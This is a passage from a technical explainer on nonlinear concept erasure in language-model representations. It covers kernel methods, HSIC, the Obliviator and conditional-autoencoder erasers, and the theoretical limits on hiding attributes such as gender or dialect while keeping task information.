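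Making the vectors fully independent of the tube would force a high error rate in detecting pneumothorax. Full independence implies demographic parity, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that under demographic parity, at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in base rates. That difference is β ≈ 0.77 here, so any pneumothorax detector built on fully independent vectors would be wrong about at least 38% of the X-rays with tubes or at least 38% of those without.

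*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that independence and separation can both hold when a task has more than two labels, provided that the groups differ only in ways that don't affect the classifier's outputs. If patients with and without tubes had a pneumothorax equally often, but those with tubes had more large ones, a detector that gave small and large cases the same output could meet both criteria. The paper describes such a match as exceedingly rare in practice, because the differences between groups come from the population and the classifier's errors come from its training.

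## Erasers that aim at full statistical independence

An eraser could avoid most of the failures described so far by making the erased representation, R = r(X), statistically independent of Z. By the data-processing inequality, no model that receives only R could then learn anything about Z. The guarantee does not cover a recipient who also knows the task label, as in the hospital example. It also does not cover the later layers of a transformer, which receive the vectors of other tokens as well. For this reason, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) edits only the final layer in an experiment on toxic text.

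An eraser can achieve independence by replacing every vector with zeros, but keeping the other information is hard. In the four-point example, x₁ alone is independent of Z and preserves one of the two bits of information in X, so an eraser can release only x₁.

### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

In the four-point example, the product x₁x₂ reveals Z, so one approach is to add such products as extra coordinates and then erase Z linearly. Kernel methods extend this idea to other features. A kernel κ(x, y) is a similarity score that equals the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(y), where Φ turns each vector into a longer list of features. For two coordinates, the kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to six features, including x₁x₂. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ|x − y|²), corresponds to infinitely many. An algorithm that needs only dot products can use these features without computing them.

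Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied RLACE's game in this way. They approximated each kernel with 1,024 features and found a projection that deletes one direction among them. They then trained a network to edit the original vectors so that their features would match the projected ones. They tested the method on word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted the label with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, the accuracies were:

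| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel | Classifier with another polynomial kernel | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mixture of all kernels | 49% | 98% | 97% |

Each eraser gave some protection against its own kernel and almost none against the others. Even a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender after polynomial erasure. The erased vectors were still useful for predicting profession, and accuracy on BERT biographies fell only from 76.93% to 74.19%.

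The equal-means theorem explains the failure. Erasure in a feature space stops predictors that are linear in those features, but other nonlinear predictors can use different features. Suppose a representation has one coordinate, x. In group A, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In group B, x is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. In both groups, x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so a degree-two polynomial eraser has nothing to remove. But |x| is always 1 in group A and never 1 in group B, so a network with four ReLU units can separate the groups perfectly.

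*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) also extended the linear eraser SAL with kernels. *LEACE* cites both kernel papers for the finding that an eraser fitted with one kernel generalises poorly to others.

### HSIC, a measure that can detect any dependence

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also measures dependence directly, using one kernel for the representation and another for the concept. It sums the squared covariances between every feature of the representation and every feature of the concept. With linear kernels, it is zero exactly when the group means are equal, which is LEACE's condition. With a Gaussian kernel on the representation, it is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. Kernels with this property are called characteristic.

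For n examples, the usual estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is the n × n table of similarities between representations, and L is the same table for concept values. H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry, which centres the tables. If the examples form two groups of equal size, and L is 1 for two examples from the same group and 0 otherwise, the formula equals a quarter of the difference between the average similarity of representations within groups and the average between groups. The within-group average includes each example's similarity to itself.

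Applied to the four points, with a Gaussian kernel whose similarity halves for every 4 units of squared distance, this gives:

| Released vector | Kernel | Average within groups | Average between groups | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁, x₂) | Gaussian | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| x₁ only | Gaussian | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

In the middle row, each point has a similarity of 1 to itself, ¼ to the other point in its group and ½ to each of the two points in the other group. The Gaussian kernel detects the dependence that the linear kernel misses, and it shows that x₁ alone is independent of Z.

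A small HSIC, unlike an HSIC of exactly zero, does not guarantee that a representation reveals little about Z. If we divide all four points by ten and keep the same kernel, HSIC falls from 0.031 to about 0.000006, although the signs still reveal Z perfectly. Simai and colleagues prove more generally that two representations can have the same HSIC with an attribute but different mutual information with it. Erasers that minimise HSIC therefore usually normalise the vectors, so that training cannot lower the score just by shrinking them.

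### Obliviator's two-step iteration

Obliviator, the eraser of Akbari and colleagues, trains a network to minimise the HSIC between its output and the concept. Kernel erasure removes the concept from one fixed feature space. Obliviator instead tries to produce vectors from which the concept stays hidden even after an adversary applies a further feature map. This problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator alternates between two steps:

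1. Train a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while raising its HSIC with the original vectors, the encoder's current input and, if available, the task labels.
2. Find functions of the encoder's output that covary as strongly as possible with those same variables but have zero covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the next encoder's input.

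The second step makes useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without this step, its accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then oscillated before gender was fully erased.

They compared Obliviator with earlier linear and nonlinear erasers on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, where the concept was whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. For each eraser they trained ten nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance on every dataset. The best earlier method remained well above chance, by the following number of percentage points:

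| Dataset | Fine-tuned BERT, task labels available | Frozen BERT, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dial-Mention (tweets) | 12 | 12 |
| Dial-Sentiment (tweets) | 13 | 9 |
| Biographies | 14 | 8 |

Downstream classifiers also became fairer. On Dial-Mention, the average difference between the two dialect groups' prediction rates fell from 0.219 to 0.006, where full independence would make it zero. On frozen BERT vectors of the biographies, the gap between women's and men's rates of correct classification fell from 0.157 to 0.046. Independence does not guarantee this second improvement, because the gap compares women and men within the same profession.

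Erasing a concept reduces task accuracy more when the concept and the task are closely related. In another test, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of each dialect among happy and sad tweets and erased dialect until probes could predict it with about 55% accuracy. When the dialects were balanced within each sentiment, accuracy at predicting sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the extra loss to the skewed sample giving a biased estimate of the true dependence. In such a sample, sentiment is evidence of dialect, so an eraser that makes the vectors independent of dialect has to remove much of the information about sentiment too.

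### A conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues use HSIC to remove the concept but not to preserve the rest. They train an encoder that turns X into a code R, and a decoder that receives both R and the true value of Z and tries to reconstruct X. The loss is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(R, Z)

Since the decoder gets Z separately, the code does not need to contain it. Only the code is released.

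A short derivation justifies the reconstruction term. Let H(X | Z) be the entropy of X given Z, the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The code is a function of X, so if it is independent of Z, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X; R) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so keeping as much information as possible means minimizing the last term, the uncertainty about X given both the code and the concept. This term is zero when X can be reconstructed perfectly from the two.

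Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the decoder reconstructs X exactly and the code is independent of Z, then I(X; R) = H(X | Z), and no other deterministic representation that is independent of Z can contain more information about X. In the four-point example, the code x₁ meets both conditions. It is independent of Z, and the decoder can recover x₂ by multiplying x₁ by +1 or −1, depending on Z.

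The paper assumes that X = f(U, Z), where f never maps two different pairs to the same vector and U, the remaining content, is independent of Z. If a code satisfies both conditions of the theorem, it is independent of Z, and X is a function of the code and Z, so the code itself can serve as U. When X cannot be split in this way, no code satisfies both conditions, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the result.

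Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to codes that meet the ideal conditions, not to the codes that training produces. They also prove that a small reconstruction error limits how much of U is lost, provided that small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U. This result does not limit how much of the concept leaks.

On the biographies, the method kept much more information about profession than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage. The table gives approximate accuracies of nonlinear probes. Always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time.

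| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The lower figure for Obliviator on BERT comes from the version without profession labels, and the higher one from the version with them. The autoencoder never uses these labels. Profession accuracy on BERT was about 80.5% before erasure, so removing nearly all detectable gender information lowered it by 6 or 7 points. Each method's reported run is the best of five random seeds, so a typical run may do worse.

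### How much an independent representation can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already derived the same upper limit, H(X | Z) bits, on the information about X that a representation independent of Z can contain. The paper assumes that X takes finitely many values and that no value occurs in more than one concept group. It shows that the limit can be reached when the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling. The eraser then matches each value in one group with an equally common value in the other and gives both the same output. In the four-point example, it can match (1, 1) with (1, −1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1), which is equivalent to releasing x₁.

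The paper states that the limit is out of reach when the distributions differ in any other way, but this is true only of deterministic erasers. A randomised eraser can reach it. For each group, the eraser divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each value of X, with lengths equal to the values' shares of that group. It then releases a random point from the input's segment. In every group, the released points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are independent of Z. Anyone who knows both the point and the group can look up the original value, so the release keeps all H(X | Z) bits. On synthetic data with unequal distributions, the paper's own randomised eraser achieved independence but kept less information than the limit allows.

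The limit, H(X | Z), falls when the concept Z and the rest of the content are statistically dependent. Suppose X records only a person's gender, which is Z, and their profession. Men and women are equally common, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Profession alone has one bit of entropy, but H(X | Z) is only 0.47 bits.

A representation can also reach the limit without being useful. In this example, a code that records only whether a person's profession is typical for their gender is 1 for 90% of the women and 90% of the men, so it is independent of gender. A decoder given the code and the gender can reconstruct X exactly, so the code meets both conditions of Theorem 1. But half the people with a typical profession are nurses and half are surgeons, so the code gives no information about profession without the gender. An eraser designed to preserve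 profession could do better, but by the earlier inequality for demographic parity, no representation independent of gender would allow more than 60% accuracy in predicting profession.

Real vectors contain far more than two attributes, and the autoencoder kept most of the profession information in the biographies. Simai and colleagues also tested entangled content in a simulation with three content coordinates, making one of them progressively more dependent on the concept. A probe for the concept stayed near chance at every level of dependence, and the other two coordinates remained almost fully recoverable. The code lost more information about the entangled coordinate as the dependence increased, but it kept most of that information up to moderate levels of dependence.

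### Tests that cover only the probes someone tried

Both recent erasers rely on probes to show that the concept is gone, but a probe can fail even when the concept is still there. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with four hidden layers, neural network probes did no better than chance on its output, while a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel was about 80% accurate on the same vectors. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine. The original output had still contained the information, in a form that was hard for the neural networks to learn.

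The autoencoder did better when Simai and colleagues tried other probes. On the biographies, a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted gender with 54% to 57% accuracy. On Dial-Mention, where chance is 50.1%, the neural network reached 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%.

A permutation test does not depend on training a probe. It compares the HSIC of the real data with the HSIC after randomly shuffling the concept labels. Simai and colleagues ran it on 20 separate samples of each size, at a level where truly independent data would fail about one test in 20. The table gives the number of samples in which the test detected dependence:

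| Tweets per sample | Original BERT vectors, either dataset | Autoencoder, Dial-Mention | Autoencoder, Dial-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 13 | 10 |

The trained codes are therefore not independent of dialect, and one of the two conditions of Theorem 1 fails in practice. The remaining dependence is weak, since detecting it takes thousands of tweets, but a recipient with a large dataset could look for it.

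### The cryptographic argument

Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no tractable method can hide a concept from every nonlinear adversary without destroying other information, unless the process that generates the data is known in detail. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, which can be infeasible if the concept is encrypted.

For example, suppose X contains a random string s and a bit b = Z XOR F(s), where F is a secret function whose outputs look random. Anyone who knows F can compute Z from s and b. To everyone else, b looks like a coin flip unrelated to Z, so probes would stay at chance and a permutation test would detect nothing with any feasible number of samples. An eraser designed to preserve everything unrelated to Z has no way to learn to remove b. Deleting all of X would remove b but also destroy the other information.

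This is an argument about the worst case, and Belrose and colleagues do not prove their conjecture. In the representations researchers usually erase concepts from, most of the information about the concept is easy to extract, as it was for gender in BERT's vectors. Encrypted information would be useless to an ordinary downstream classifier, which has no access to F either. It would matter mainly for privacy, if someone who knew F obtained the vectors.

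The 2026 results show that erasers can hide gender from a wide range of nonlinear probes while keeping most of the information about profession, which had looked doubtful after the kernel experiments. They do not refute the conjecture, which concerns all adversaries, because the permutation test still finds some dependence that a better probe might exploit. Akbari and colleagues say that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem. For the trained autoencoder, too, no theorem limits how accurately an untested classifier could predict the concept.
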